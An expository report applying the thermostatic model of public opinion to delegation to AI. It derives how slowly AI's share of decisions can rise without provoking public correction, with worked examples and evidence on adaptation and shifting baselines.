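# Can AI delegation grow too slowly for the public to object? Rate thresholds in thermostatic models of opinion

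## What does it mean to say the public acts as a thermostat?

The thermostatic model is a political science theory of how public opinion and government policy affect each other. People compare current policy with the policy they want. When government does less than they want, they ask for more, and when it does more than they want, they ask for less. Once policy comes close to what they want, demand for change fades. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave the model its name and standard form, using American opinion on federal spending. Political scientists have since tested it in Britain, Canada and several other democracies.

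Citizens need little expertise for the model to work. They must notice roughly which way policy is going and have some sense of whether they want it to go that way. A household thermostat similarly needs a reading of the room and a set temperature. Unlike that temperature, the public's preference is not set from outside, and it can drift.

### More, less or about right

Few people could say how many billions their country should spend on defence, and Wlezien thought that crediting individuals with specific preferred levels of spending would "border on the absurd". But people can say whether the government is spending too much, too little or about the right amount, and American pollsters have asked the question that way nearly every year since 1973. The answer is a relative preference, which measures the difference between what people want and what they think they have. The level they want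 is their absolute preference, which pollsters hardly ever observe.

Wlezien wrote the relation as R = P* - P, where P is policy, such as the defence budget, and P* is the level the public prefers, which he took to be the median citizen's position. R is the relative preference, which is positive when the public wants more.

Suppose the median citizen would be content with a defence budget of 100 billion dollars and the government spends 90 billion. R is +10, and the public tells pollsters it wants more spending. The legislature raises the budget to 97 billion, and R falls to +3. The next year it raises the budget to 104 billion, so R is -4 and the public wants cuts. Opinion has moved from "too little" to "too much", even though P* has stayed at 100 billion and no one has changed their mind about the right size of the budget.

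Something like this happened in the United States in the 1980s. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), in *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, the political scientist Stuart Soroka recalled that Americans wanted much more defence spending in 1980, and that support for further increases fell after Ronald Reagan gave them large ones. His other example is George W. Bush's tax cuts. Afterwards, the belief that taxes were too high declined, most of all among the richer citizens who gained most from the cuts. This supports the model, because a general change in national mood would not obviously have been larger among people who gained more.

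Polls do not measure R in dollars, so Wlezien used net support, the percentage of respondents who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". Net support captures the direction of public preference well but its strength poorly. Depending on the programme and the year, between 25 and 50% of his respondents chose "about the right amount", a group that includes people on the verge of wanting more or less. A small gap between the spending people want and actual spending can therefore easily go undetected.

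### From complaint to correction

So far the model describes only what people tell pollsters, and policy changes only if officials act on it. *Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2004) writes the public's response to spending and policymakers' response to the public as two equations, and estimates them for the United States, Britain and Canada. In the public's equation, relative preferences fall when spending rises. In the policymakers' equation, this year's change in spending depends on last year's relative preference, along with other influences such as which party governs. The equation uses last year's preference because legislators settle most of a budget the year before the money is spent.

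The product of the two effects is the share of a gap that the system closes each year. For domestic spending as a whole, Soroka and Wlezien estimate this share at about 31% in the United States, 29% in Britain and 9% in Canada. At those rates, a sudden rise in the public's wish for more spending would halve in about two years in the United States and Britain and in about seven in Canada. These figures are rough because each rests on fewer than thirty yearly observations, some of which the researchers interpolated.

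The speed of correction is the product of the two effects, so it is zero if either effect is zero. Britain comes close to being an example. The British public reacted to spending on health, education and roads, but when Soroka and Wlezien looked at one programme at a time, they found that governments reliably followed opinion only on defence and health. They attributed the weak response on other programmes to the freedom that a parliamentary system gives a cabinet. Opinion did show an effect on domestic spending as a whole. They also caution that, in both the British and American results, politicians and voters may be reacting to some third thing, in which case policy would track opinion even if officials paid no attention to it.

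The public can also fail to react, usually because people lack information. Wlezien found no reliable response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and he thought most people get little news about these subjects. Soroka (2017), in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*, reported estimates from 13 countries that point the same way. Where the national government holds most of the power, as in Ireland, a rise in spending worth 1% of national income lowered net support for more spending by 2.33 points. Where regional and local governments share more of the power, as in Norway, the drop was 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from zero. His explanation is that people find it harder to see what "the government" is doing when several governments are involved. Defence spending is easier to follow. He and his colleagues counted over 600,000 articles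 on defence in two American newspapers between 1980 and 2015, and about 40% of them mentioned spending.

### When the preferred level moves

Wlezien notes that the public's favoured temperature "itself can change", so R can shrink either because policy has moved towards the public's preference or because that preference has moved towards policy.

In the earlier example, the defence budget is 104, the public wants 100, and R is -4. If the legislature corrects this by cutting the budget to 101, R rises to -1 and the complaints mostly stop. If the legislature does nothing, people may get used to the larger budget over some years, until the median citizen would be content with 103. R is then also -1, and the complaints have mostly stopped. A pollster who asks "too much, too little or about right" gets the same answers in both cases.

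In Wlezien's account, P* moves in response to things other than the policy itself. He tied preferred defence spending to how threatening Americans found the Soviet Union and preferred social spending to how they expected the economy to do, and his regressions also implied a steady upward drift in both. None of this requires that getting more defence makes people want more of it. Whether preferences follow policy in this way is an empirical question that the equation R = P* - P leaves open.

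In at least one well-documented case, R changed little while P* moved. Soroka showed that Americans' net support for welfare spending was about the same in the 2010s as some forty years earlier, but when he and Wlezien accounted for actual government spending, they estimated that the preferred level had risen substantially. They attribute the rise largely to economic conditions, so the case doesn't prove that people adapt to whatever they get. It does show that stable answers to a relative question are weak evidence of a settled public.

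### Delegation to AI

The same arithmetic can describe delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system handle a task or decision that a person used to handle. A bank delegates when a model approves loans that a loan officer used to approve, whether or not customers know. Someone who asks a chatbot a question they would never have asked a person is using AI but not delegating, so wider use is only a rough measure of delegation. Surveys of use also usually count people, so someone who has handed over one task counts the same as someone who has handed over twenty.

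The actual level, L, is the share of some activity that AI does or decides, in percentage points. The preferred level, N, is the share the public would be content with at that moment. The opinion gap, G = L - N, is positive when AI does more than people would like. Its sign is the reverse of Wlezien's R because the complaint at issue is about having too much.

Whether people act on the gap depends on two further quantities. The adaptation rate, a, is the fraction of the gap that closes each year as people get used to the change and their preferred level shifts. The tolerance, θ, is the size of gap at which people begin to press for a correction, meaning a law, rule, vote or organised refusal that slows or reverses the change. Wlezien's equations contain no tolerance, so in them any widening of the gap moves the polls a little. Heating thermostats have one because a boiler that responded to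 every tenth of a degree would switch on and off all day. The large middle category in the spending polls is a reason to think that publics have one too.

Suppose AI decides 20% of loan applications, the public is content with that, and lenders then raise the share to 30%. Let the adaptation rate be 0.2 per year and the tolerance 6 points. If lenders make the change overnight, the gap between the actual and preferred shares is 10 points, which exceeds the tolerance, and people press for a rule. If lenders raise the share by one point a year for ten years, the preferred share rises too, the gap stays below 5 points, and nobody objects. The rate threshold, r*, is the speed that separates these two outcomes. In this simplest case, it equals the adaptation rate times the tolerance, or 1.2 points a year.

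This arithmetic doesn't imply that the slow path is bad. The gap closes whether people stop minding because they have seen the loans model work and learned that their worry was mistaken, or because they have forgotten what a loan officer could do for them.

### Why the question comes up for AI

The case for worrying about slow change comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned an abrupt takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, none of which looks like a takeover. People have some explicit control over these systems, through means such as voting and consumer choice. They also have implicit control, because firms, governments and cultural institutions have so far needed human labour and thought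 to function. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the implicit control weakens, and the explicit control may weaken with it. Competition gives each firm a reason to hand over more authority to AI, even where firms collectively might prefer not to.

In thermostatic terms, the argument gives three ways correction could fail. People may not notice that L is rising. They may notice and object, but through votes and purchases that no longer influence institutions. Or AI may increasingly shape the culture in which people form their preferences, so that N rises along with L. The rate threshold bears most directly on the third. The first two could prevent correction even if the public's preferences never changed.

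*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It starts from the claim that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption. The assumption matters less for thresholds than for catastrophe, because the public's preferred level of delegation can follow an actual level that rises for ten years and then stops.

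### Governments do not set the level of AI use

A harder problem is that Wlezien built the thermostat for government policy. Congress sets the defence budget, the public judges it, and Congress can change it the following year, so officials control the same thing that people judge. Most delegation to AI is private. Banks, employers, software firms, schools and individuals decide on it for their own reasons, and the government does not choose L. It can tax, license or forbid delegation, or require a person to review certain decisions. The original model fits unchanged only where the state itself delegates, as when an agency uses AI to screen benefit claims.

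This adds a step between complaint and correction. Someone who thinks there is too much AI in hiring has to want a rule about it, the rule has to pass, and employers have to comply. A person can think there is too much AI without thinking there is too little regulation of it, perhaps because they distrust regulators more than they dislike the software. Reporters also have no annual appropriation to cover. If Norwegians have trouble following what several layers of government spend, following what millions of firms delegate must be harder.

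The mismatch does not rule the model out. Soroka notes that publics respond to real-world conditions as well as to policy, and the spread of AI, like unemployment, is a condition that governments influence but do not set. People can also resist private adoption without a legislature, by refusing to buy or work with a system they dislike, which they cannot do with a defence budget. One customer's refusal does little, though, unless others join in.

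It is less clear what sort of issue AI is. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, the thermostat fits issues on which the political parties differ, because a change of government leads people to expect a change of policy and react against it. Where the parties do not differ, people have no such change to react against. On issues of cultural change, opinion moves in one direction for a long time as social values shift. If delegation to AI is an issue of that last kind, the preferred level could rise for decades for reasons that have little to do with how fast the actual level is rising.

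## How slow must a change be to go unopposed for good?

When lenders in the earlier example handed AI ten more points of their loan decisions overnight, people objected. When they spread the same ten points over ten years, nobody did. Two assumptions are enough to find the speed at which objections begin. One concerns how people adjust: the preferred level, N, moves towards the actual level, L, at a speed proportional to the distance between them. In symbols,

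dN/dt = a(L - N)

where dN/dt is the speed of the preferred level in points a year. If a is 0.2 and the actual level is 10 points above the preferred one, the preferred level is rising at 2 points a year. The other assumption is that the actual level rises by the same number of points, r, every year, whatever the public thinks of it. Some people never give up an old standard, and real changes speed up, slow down and meet resistance, but the simple case shows where a threshold comes from.

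### The gap under a steady rise

Suppose the public starts out content, so that the opinion gap, G = L - N, is zero. From then on the rise in the actual level adds r points a year to the gap, and adaptation takes off aG points a year. The gap therefore changes at the speed

dG/dt = r - aG

At first the gap is small, people adjust slowly, and the gap widens by nearly r points a year. As it widens they adjust faster. The widening stops when adaptation removes as much as the rise adds, which happens when aG = r, or G = r/a. The whole path, with t as the number of years since the rise began, is

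G(t) = (r/a)(1 - e^(-at))

The term e^(-at) shrinks from 1 towards 0, so the gap rises from zero and levels off just below r/a. It reaches 63% of r/a after 1/a years and 95% after 3/a years.

People press for a correction when the gap reaches the tolerance, θ. If r/a is no larger than θ, the gap never gets there, however long the rise goes on. The rate threshold is therefore

r* = aθ

This product is also the fastest the preferred level can move while people are still within their tolerance, because at a gap of θ they adjust by aθ points a year. If the actual level rises faster than that, the preferred level can match its speed only once the gap exceeds θ, when people have already begun to object.

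The gap between actual and preferred delegation never closes while delegation keeps rising. Once the gap levels off, the preferred level also rises by r points a year, so pollsters who asked whether there was "too much" or "too little" delegation would get much the same answer each year, as they did on welfare spending.

The adjustment rule makes the preferred level a weighted average of all past actual levels, with recent years counting for more. The average age of the levels in this weighted average is 1/a years, so during a steady rise the preferred level equals the actual level 1/a years ago. If a is 0.2, the public is content with the level of five years ago, and the gap, r/a, is the change since then. Forecasts based on moving averages lag in the same way. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* plots examples in which forecasts that average the last 3, 5, 9 and 19 observations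 trail turning points in the data by about 2, 3, 5 and 10 periods, the average ages of the observations used.

### Why "slower than people adapt" is incomplete

A change goes unopposed for good if it is slower than the adaptation rate multiplied by the gap people tolerate. The adaptation rate alone doesn't set the threshold, because the rate of change r is in points a year and the adaptation rate a is a fraction per year. Suppose r is 2 points a year and a is 0.2. If people tolerate a gap of 5 points, the threshold is 1 point a year and the rise is too fast. If they tolerate 15, the threshold is 3 points a year and the same rise never draws a correction.

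The comparison can also be made in years. The actual level takes θ/r years to move by one whole tolerance, and people take about 1/a years to adjust. The change goes unopposed if θ/r is longer than 1/a. Suppose the tolerance is 15 points and people take 5 years to adjust. A rise of 2 points a year takes 7.5 years to cover the tolerance, so it goes unopposed. A rise of 5 points a year takes only 3 years, so people eventually object.

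Mathematicians make the same distinction when they study rate-induced tipping, in which a system loses track of an equilibrium that moves too quickly. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) points out that a system can tip even when its input changes much more slowly than the system converges on its equilibrium, because a small change in the input may move the equilibrium a long way.

The tolerance and the speed must also refer to the same quantity. For example, a researcher cannot compare growth in the share of adults who have used a chatbot with a tolerance for the share of loan decisions that software makes.

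### A worked example

Suppose the adaptation rate is 0.2 per year and the tolerance is 15 points, so the threshold is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points a year. These values are illustrative, not survey estimates.

At 2 points a year, the gap is 1.8 points after one year, 6.3 after five and 8.6 after ten, and it levels off at 10. After 30 years the actual level has risen by 60 points and the preferred level by 50, and no correction has occurred. If a pollster had described the final level to the same public at the start, the gap would have been 60 points, four times the tolerance.

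At 5 points a year the gap is heading for 25, and it passes 15 on the way. To find when, set G(T) equal to θ, which gives e^(-aT) = 1 - aθ/r, and take natural logarithms:

T = -(1/a) ln(1 - aθ/r)

Here aθ/r is 0.6, the logarithm of 0.4 is -0.916, and T is about 4.6 years. By then the actual level has moved about 23 points and the preferred level about 8. If r is at or below aθ, the formula requires the logarithm of zero or a negative number, so T has no value and opposition never begins.

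| Rise in the actual level, points a year | Size the gap heads towards | Years until the gap reaches 15 | Total rise in the actual level by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | never | no limit |
| 2 | 10 | never | no limit |
| 3 | 15 | never | no limit |
| 3.1 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 53 |
| 3.5 | 17.5 | 9.7 | 34 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.6 | 23 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.8 | 18 |

The threshold is sharp only in the very long run. A rise of 3.1 points a year is above it, yet the public takes 17 years to start objecting, and 53 points of change have gone through by then. Over any period a government or company plans for, there is little practical difference between rises of 2.9 and 3.1 points a year.

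Real changes also end, so some can go faster than r* without opposition. A share cannot rise beyond 100%, and most stop well short. A rise that stops after 20 points can go as fast as 6.6 points a year, over about three years, without the gap reaching 15 points. A rise of less than 15 points can happen at any speed. For a rise of 60 points, the limit is 3.06 points a year, almost the same as r*. So r* is a good approximation for changes several times larger than the tolerance, but it is too strict for smaller ones.

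Because r* is the product of the adaptation rate and the tolerance, uncertainty about the two compounds. If the adaptation rate is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and the tolerance between 10 and 20 points, the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 6 points a year, and five of the seven speeds in the table would be impossible to classify.

### The same sixty points at once

Now suppose the actual level rises by 60 points overnight and stays there, so the gap on the first day is 60. If nobody reverses the change, people get used to it and the gap shrinks as 60e^(-0.2t), falling to 15 after about seven years. Until then the public presses for a law or a ban, and it will quite likely get one. If it does not, the gap after 30 years is a fraction of a point, compared with 10 in the slow version.

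The public ends up wanting the same level on either path. Its total dissatisfaction, measured by adding up each year's gap, including the years after the slow rise stops, is also the same. The preferred level has to move 60 points, and it moves 0.2 points a year for each point of gap, so the yearly gaps must add up to 60/0.2 = 300 point-years. A slower change spreads that total over more years.

Slow change therefore escapes opposition only if people, or the institutions that hear from them, ignore small gaps. Wlezien's equations include no such tolerance, so a gap of 10 points that lasts six years puts as much total pressure on policy as a gap of 60 points that lasts one year. If opinion works like that, change at any speed meets opposition, and adaptation alone does not produce a threshold.

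### One survey a year

Pollsters and statistical agencies usually report once a year, so researchers tend to write the adjustment rule in yearly steps. Let λ be the share of the gap that people close each year. If they adjust to the level they saw last year, then

N(this year) = N(last year) + λ[L(last year) - N(last year)]

*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) uses this form to describe how people get used to good and bad circumstances. In its example, a quantity such as hours of sunshine or encyclopedias sold takes the values 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5 from Monday to Sunday, and the share is one half. On Tuesday the person is used to 3, so 5 is a good day. By Friday, after Wednesday's 12, the person is used to 6, so 5 is a disappointment. By Sunday, 5 is almost neutral.

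With a steady rise of r per year, each year's gap is r plus the part of last year's gap that people did not close: G(this year) = (1 - λ)G(last year) + r. The gap stops changing when it equals r/λ.

People may instead adjust to the level they see this year. They then close a share λ of both the old gap and the new rise, so G(this year) = (1 - λ)[G(last year) + r], and the long-run gap is r(1 - λ)/λ. That is smaller by r, one year's rise.

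With an adjustment rate λ of 0.2, a tolerance of 15 points and a rise of 2 points a year, the long-run gap is 10 points if people adjust to last year's level and 8 if they adjust to this year's. The gap eventually exceeds the tolerance if the rise is faster than 3 points a year under the first rule, or 3.75 under the second. A rise of 3.5 points a year would therefore meet opposition only under the first rule. At 5 points a year, the gap passes 15 in the fifth year under the first rule and in the seventh under the second, so the second lets through 10 more points of change before people object. The thresholds are further apart when people adjust faster. At λ = 0.5, they are 7.5 and 15 points a year.

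The continuous version falls between the two. An adaptation rate of 0.2 closes about 18% of a gap in a year, not 20%, because the gap shrinks as people adjust to it. To match a λ of 0.2, a has to be 0.223, which gives a long-run gap of about 9 in the example. Using an estimate from yearly surveys directly as a in r* = aθ causes a small error here, and a larger one if people adjust quickly.

The yearly rule is the same as exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method in which the new estimate is the old one plus a share of the latest error. The University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory*, a set of teaching pages, shows that the method's estimates trail a series that rises by 1 each period, and trail it further when the share is smaller. With shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula for adjusting to the current level gives lags of 1.5, 4 and 9.

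### Where the equation comes from

Economists took up the rule in the 1950s to describe expectations. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, applied it to producers who must decide how much to supply before they know the price. As the mathematicians Gaffney and Pearce restate it, producers revise the price they expect in proportion to the difference between the actual price and the one they had expected. If they revise by the whole difference, they expect the next price to equal the last one. Arrow and Nerlove (1958), in *A Note on Expectations and Stability*, credit the idea to "Cagan and others". Partial-adjustment models have the same form. For example, a firm that wants more machines than it owns closes part of the shortfall each year.

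The economists' version also has a known weakness when a series rises steadily. Mincer (1969), in *Models of Adaptive Forecasting*, lists the rule's advantages: it needs only one coefficient, it describes people who learn from their mistakes, and it is the best linear forecast for certain kinds of series. But he adds that when a series has a trend, an unbiased forecast needs different weights. A producer who applied the ordinary rule to a price that rose every year would guess too low every year, and ought to notice.

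Whether this counts against the threshold depends on whether a preferred level works like a forecast, which people have a reason to correct when it is wrong. Someone who would be content with AI making 40% of loan decisions has made no error when the figure turns out to be 50%, so they don't have to learn the trend. Still, what people accept depends partly on what they regard as normal, and they may come to regard the growth itself as normal. Frederick and Loewenstein call adaptation to an expected future "feedforward". One of their examples is a finding by van Praag and his colleagues that the income people consider sufficient depends partly on what they expect to earn.

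Feedforward can raise or lower the threshold. If people in the running example adjust to the level they expect in two years, the long-run gap falls from 5r to 3r and the threshold rises from 3 to 5 points a year. But people may also object earlier, because they compare the level they expect in two years with the level they prefer today. The gap is then 7r, and the threshold drops to about 2.1 points a year. Both responses seem plausible for AI, since much of the public argument is about what the systems will do next.

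The mathematics of the threshold comes from the study of tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2018) analyses a linear system that follows a moving equilibrium and loses track of it if the distance between them reaches a fixed "tipping radius". When the equilibrium moves at a constant speed, the distance settles at that speed divided by the rate at which the system closes in, and the system keeps up as long as this distance is less than the radius. If the system is the preferred level, the equilibrium is the actual level and the radius is the tolerance, the condition becomes r < aθ. The paper was written with climate in mind, and neither it nor the economists apply the result to public opinion. This report makes that application and adds the trigger times, the comparison with a sudden jump and the calculations about feedforward. All of these follow from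 the equations, but no survey has confirmed them.

In one of their examples, the pull towards the equilibrium weakens as the system falls behind, and the linear formula, with the radius set at the point where the pull vanishes, overstates the critical speed by a factor of four. Opinion could behave the same way if people accept small departures from what they are used to but treat large ones as an imposition and stop adjusting. If adaptation in the running example fades steadily as the gap grows, and stops altogether at a gap of 15, the preferred level never moves faster than 0.75 points a year, a speed it reaches at a gap of 7.5. The threshold is then 0.75 points a year instead of 3. A rise of 2 points a year, which went unopposed for good under the simple rule, now draws a correction after about ten years.

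Experimenters have measured a rate threshold in nerves, but only under some conditions. The physiologist A. V. Hill proposed in 1936 that a nerve's firing threshold rises while a current flows through it, a process physiologists call accommodation. A current that grows quickly overtakes the threshold and the nerve fires, while one that grows slowly enough never catches up. The firing threshold corresponds to N + θ, the highest level the public will put up with. Hennings, Arendt-Nielsen and Andersen (2005), in *Breakdown of accommodation in nerve*, report that researchers have found Hill's critical speed, the rate of rise below which a nerve never fires, in laboratory preparations and in fibres whose resting voltage had already shifted towards firing. Under normal physiological conditions, however, the nerve fires at nearly the same current however slowly the current rises. In their computer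 model, this happens because of a small sodium current that does not switch off. *Quantitative Modeling of Currents from a Voltage Gated Ion Channel* quotes a 1952 passage in which Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that their model of the nerve membrane would never fire if the current rose slowly enough. According to a later theoretical study that Hennings and colleagues cite, the model does fire. *Relation Between Accommodation and Minimal Gradient* describes experiments on dogs in which a current that rose too slowly failed to stimulate heart muscle, even though the muscle's threshold had not risen during the rise. A missing response to slow change is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, including when the public does not object.

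In psychology the idea goes back to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory. According to *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (2018), the theory began as an explanation of colour vision and later reached economists who worked on welfare. The adaptation level is the strength of a stimulus that people experience as neutral, and the preferred level N is its counterpart for policy. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in this level from desensitisation, in which people react less to everything. They give the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell who is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better. Once his adaptation level has shifted, he feels all right in the small cell and wants the larger one more than before. If he were desensitised instead, he would care less about either cell.

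A shift in the public's adaptation level raises N but leaves the tolerance θ unchanged, so people used to a great deal of AI would still object to a sudden further increase. Desensitisation raises θ and therefore the threshold, so after each slow change the public would more easily accept a faster one. A third possibility is sensitisation, in which exposure makes a thing more irritating, as with a disliked roommate. The preferred level then moves away from the actual one, the gap grows faster than the level itself, and slowing the change only gives the irritation more time to build.

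Most of the evidence on adaptation concerns individuals and their own lives, and Frederick and Loewenstein list several reasons to doubt that one constant rate describes even this kind of adaptation. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations. If so, a rate measured on pay rises would be too high for an unwelcome change, and so would a threshold based on it. Other critics found that extreme experiences move the adaptation level less than Helson predicted, and that people judge by rank as well as by average. A salesman who earns 0, 95, 100, 100 and 90 dollars on successive days may think the 90 good, because it is well above the middle of the range, or poor, because he earned more on most of the other days.

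Under Helson's own formula, no rise that continues is slow enough to go unopposed for good. A rate threshold exists only if people give less weight to older experiences, and Helson took the adaptation level to be a plain average of past levels, in which an experience from ten years ago counts as much as one from last week. The preferred level therefore falls further and further behind a steady rise. If people average only over the years since the rise began, the preferred level has risen half as far as the actual level at any moment, so with a tolerance of 15 points they object once the actual level has risen by 30. If they also remember the years before the rise, they object sooner.

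## What if people never fully adjust?

Helson's plain average removes the threshold because old experiences never lose their weight. The threshold can also disappear under a less extreme assumption, that people get used to most of a change but keep part of their earlier preference. For example, someone can grow comfortable with software that ranks loan applications and still believe that a person should decide who gets a mortgage.

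If delegation jumps 60 points overnight and people adapt fully, the gap between the actual and preferred levels eventually closes. If a fifth of the preferred level instead stays tied to the old level, the preferred level rises by only 48 points, and a gap of 12 points remains permanently. In the running example, with an adaptation rate of 0.2 and a tolerance of 15 points, the public would then object for about 14 years rather than 7.

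### A gap that keeps growing

Let w be the share of the preferred level that follows the actual level at the rate a. The rest, 1 - w, is the anchor share, and it stays at L(0), the level at which the change began. If M stands for the part that follows, the preferred level is

N = wM + (1 - w)L(0)

Subtracting this from the actual level gives the gap:

G = w(L - M) + (1 - w)(L - L(0))

L - M is the gap of the simple case, which is (r/a)(1 - e^(-at)) when the actual level rises steadily. L - L(0) is the whole change so far, or rt. Together they give

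G(t) = (1 - w)rt + w(r/a)(1 - e^(-at))

The second term levels off at wr/a, but the first grows by (1 - w)r points every year. On a scale with no upper end, the gap therefore eventually exceeds any tolerance at any speed above zero, and going slowly only delays the objections.

Under full adaptation, a rise of 2 points a year never meets opposition. With w at 0.8, the gap reaches 15 points after about 18 years, when the actual level has risen by 36 points. The two cases look alike for much of that time. After ten years the gap is 10.9 points with the anchor and 8.6 without it, a difference that would hardly show up in a poll asking "too much, too little or about right".

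At 1 point a year, objections start after 55 years, and at half a point a year, they start after 130. Even if the rise is slow enough for the adapting part to keep up completely, the public objects once the total change reaches θ/(1 - w), which is 75 points here. So with a fixed anchor, public acceptance ultimately depends on the size of the change.

But AI cannot make more than 100% of loan decisions. Suppose the anchor share is only 5%, and AI's share of decisions starts at zero and rises by 2 points a year. After 50 years, AI makes every decision and the gap is 14.5 points. AI's share can't rise any further, so the gap then shrinks towards 5 points and no correction ever comes.

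For a change of total size S, the part of the gap that never closes is (1 - w)S, where 1 - w is the anchor share. If that part exceeds the tolerance, people object however slow the change is. For a change from 0 to 100 with a tolerance of 15, they do so whenever the anchor share is above 15%. Below 15% there is still a rate threshold, but even a small anchor lowers it substantially, from 3 points a year with no anchor to about 2.1 with an anchor share of 5% and about 1.1 with 10%.

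### When the people who remember die

An anchor that exists only in people's memories does not outlast them. As people who grew up with the old level die, people who grew up with a newer one take their place. Suppose this moves the anchored part of the public's preference towards the current level at a rate m of 0.02 a year. The anchored part then obeys the same rule as the adapting part, only ten times more slowly, and the gap becomes

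G(t) = w(r/a)(1 - e^(-at)) + (1 - w)(r/m)(1 - e^(-mt))

Both terms now level off, so the long-run gap is r(w/a + (1 - w)/m). The threshold returns at

r* = θ/(w/a + (1 - w)/m)

The expression under θ is the average number of years by which the preferred level lags the actual one. With w at 0.8, the adapting part contributes 4 years and the anchored part 10, so the threshold rate is 15/14, or about 1.1 points a year. If the actual level rises 2 points a year, the gap would eventually reach 28 points. It reaches 15 points after about 22 years, four years later than with a permanent anchor, and by then the actual level has risen 44 points.

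The table compares the three cases for the running example, with an anchor share of 20% in the last two columns. Each entry gives the years until the public objects, then the total rise in points by that time.

| Rise, points a year | Full adaptation | Anchor never moves | Anchor moves at 0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 130 years, 65 points | never |
| 1 | never | 55 years, 55 points | never |
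| 2 | never | 18 years, 36 points | 22 years, 44 points |
| 3 | never | 8.6 years, 26 points | 9.0 years, 27 points |
| 5 | 4.6 years, 23 points | 4.0 years, 20 points | 4.1 years, 20 points |

Anchors matter most when change is slow. If delegation grows by 5 points a year, the public objects after four to five years in every column, but at 1 point a year the outcome depends entirely on whether the anchor moves.

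How fast the anchored part moves is hard to estimate. An m of 0.02 implies that the average memory behind it is 50 years old. If the average adult instead formed a sense of what is normal about 30 years ago, the lag falls to 10 years and the threshold rises to 1.5 points a year. People also leave jobs and towns long before they die. If the relevant memory is that of an occupation's workers, and a tenth of them leave each year, the threshold is 2.5 points a year and the rise of 2 points a year is never opposed.

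The formula also treats the anchor as part of everyone's preference, but it could instead belong to a minority. Suppose one person in five never adapts and everyone else adapts fully. If delegation grows by 2 points a year, that fifth objects after seven and a half years, while the others never do. Wlezien's median citizen is in the majority that adapts, so a correction depends on whether the minority can win one.

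### Does each generation start afresh?

The idea that a society can forget in this way comes from fisheries science. Pauly (1995), in the one-page essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as its baseline and measures losses from there. When stocks shrink over several careers, each generation sees only a modest part of the decline. Under this account, the baseline moves as new people arrive, even if no individual adapts.

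In Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast, for example, 73% of older beach-net fishers recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Fishers there have also turned to species that earlier fishers ignored or used as bait.

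The most extensive test is *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), a review of 73 studies from 30 countries. It compared what different age groups regarded as the normal state of nature, or how much change they had noticed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 55 clearly showed a higher baseline among older people and nine clearly showed a higher one among younger people. Older people's baselines tended to be higher for fish stocks, climate and pollution, and in both rich and poor countries. Some differences were large. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worse water quality and scarcer water was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones.

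This is good evidence that age groups differ, but weaker evidence that baselines move over time. Each study surveyed people only once, so none can show whether a population's baseline fell or the groups differed for some other reason. The reviewers counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. They also suspect that some researchers never published null results, especially on fisheries, where 22 of 23 measures fitted the theory. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, and few studies had records to check their memories against. Soga and Gaston doubt that this bias explains much, since almost all the sites really had deteriorated.

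Another difficulty is that measures of perceived change don't show what level people prefer. A 25-year-old fisher who reports less decline than a 70-year-old may be right, because he has lived through less of it.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, came closer to measuring the preferred level. They asked 330 people in Britain about long-term changes in ten bird species and compared the answers with survey data on the birds. Older people's answers matched the data better. For three declining species, older people were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation. This links lost knowledge to weaker demand for a correction for some species, though age groups may differ in their concern for birds for reasons unrelated to memory.

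Two later studies cast doubt on using age to measure who remembers. One of them, *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Most respondents judged the changes correctly. How long they had known the place predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. Some who had known it before the recovery began still reported only improvement. Gao and colleagues call this personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a different past come to believe that it resembled the present. An anchor can therefore fade within one lifetime, and a town with many newcomers can lose it faster than the death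 rate implies.

Elsewhere, young people seem to learn what older people know. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, asked 210 residents of two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood. Perceptions were fairly stable across age groups in both places, although the researchers had expected younger people beside the more degraded forest to have noticed less change. They also traced who had taught whom about the plants, and the network beside the better-protected forest looked more likely to survive the loss of some of its members. Two communities are too few to show how common this is, but such teaching would lower m, because newcomers would learn part of the old reference point along with the knowledge of the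 plants.

### How much do individuals change?

Shifting baselines come from the arrival of new people, while w depends on how far people already alive revise what they want. The two are easy to confuse in data on whole populations, but researchers can separate them with panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly.

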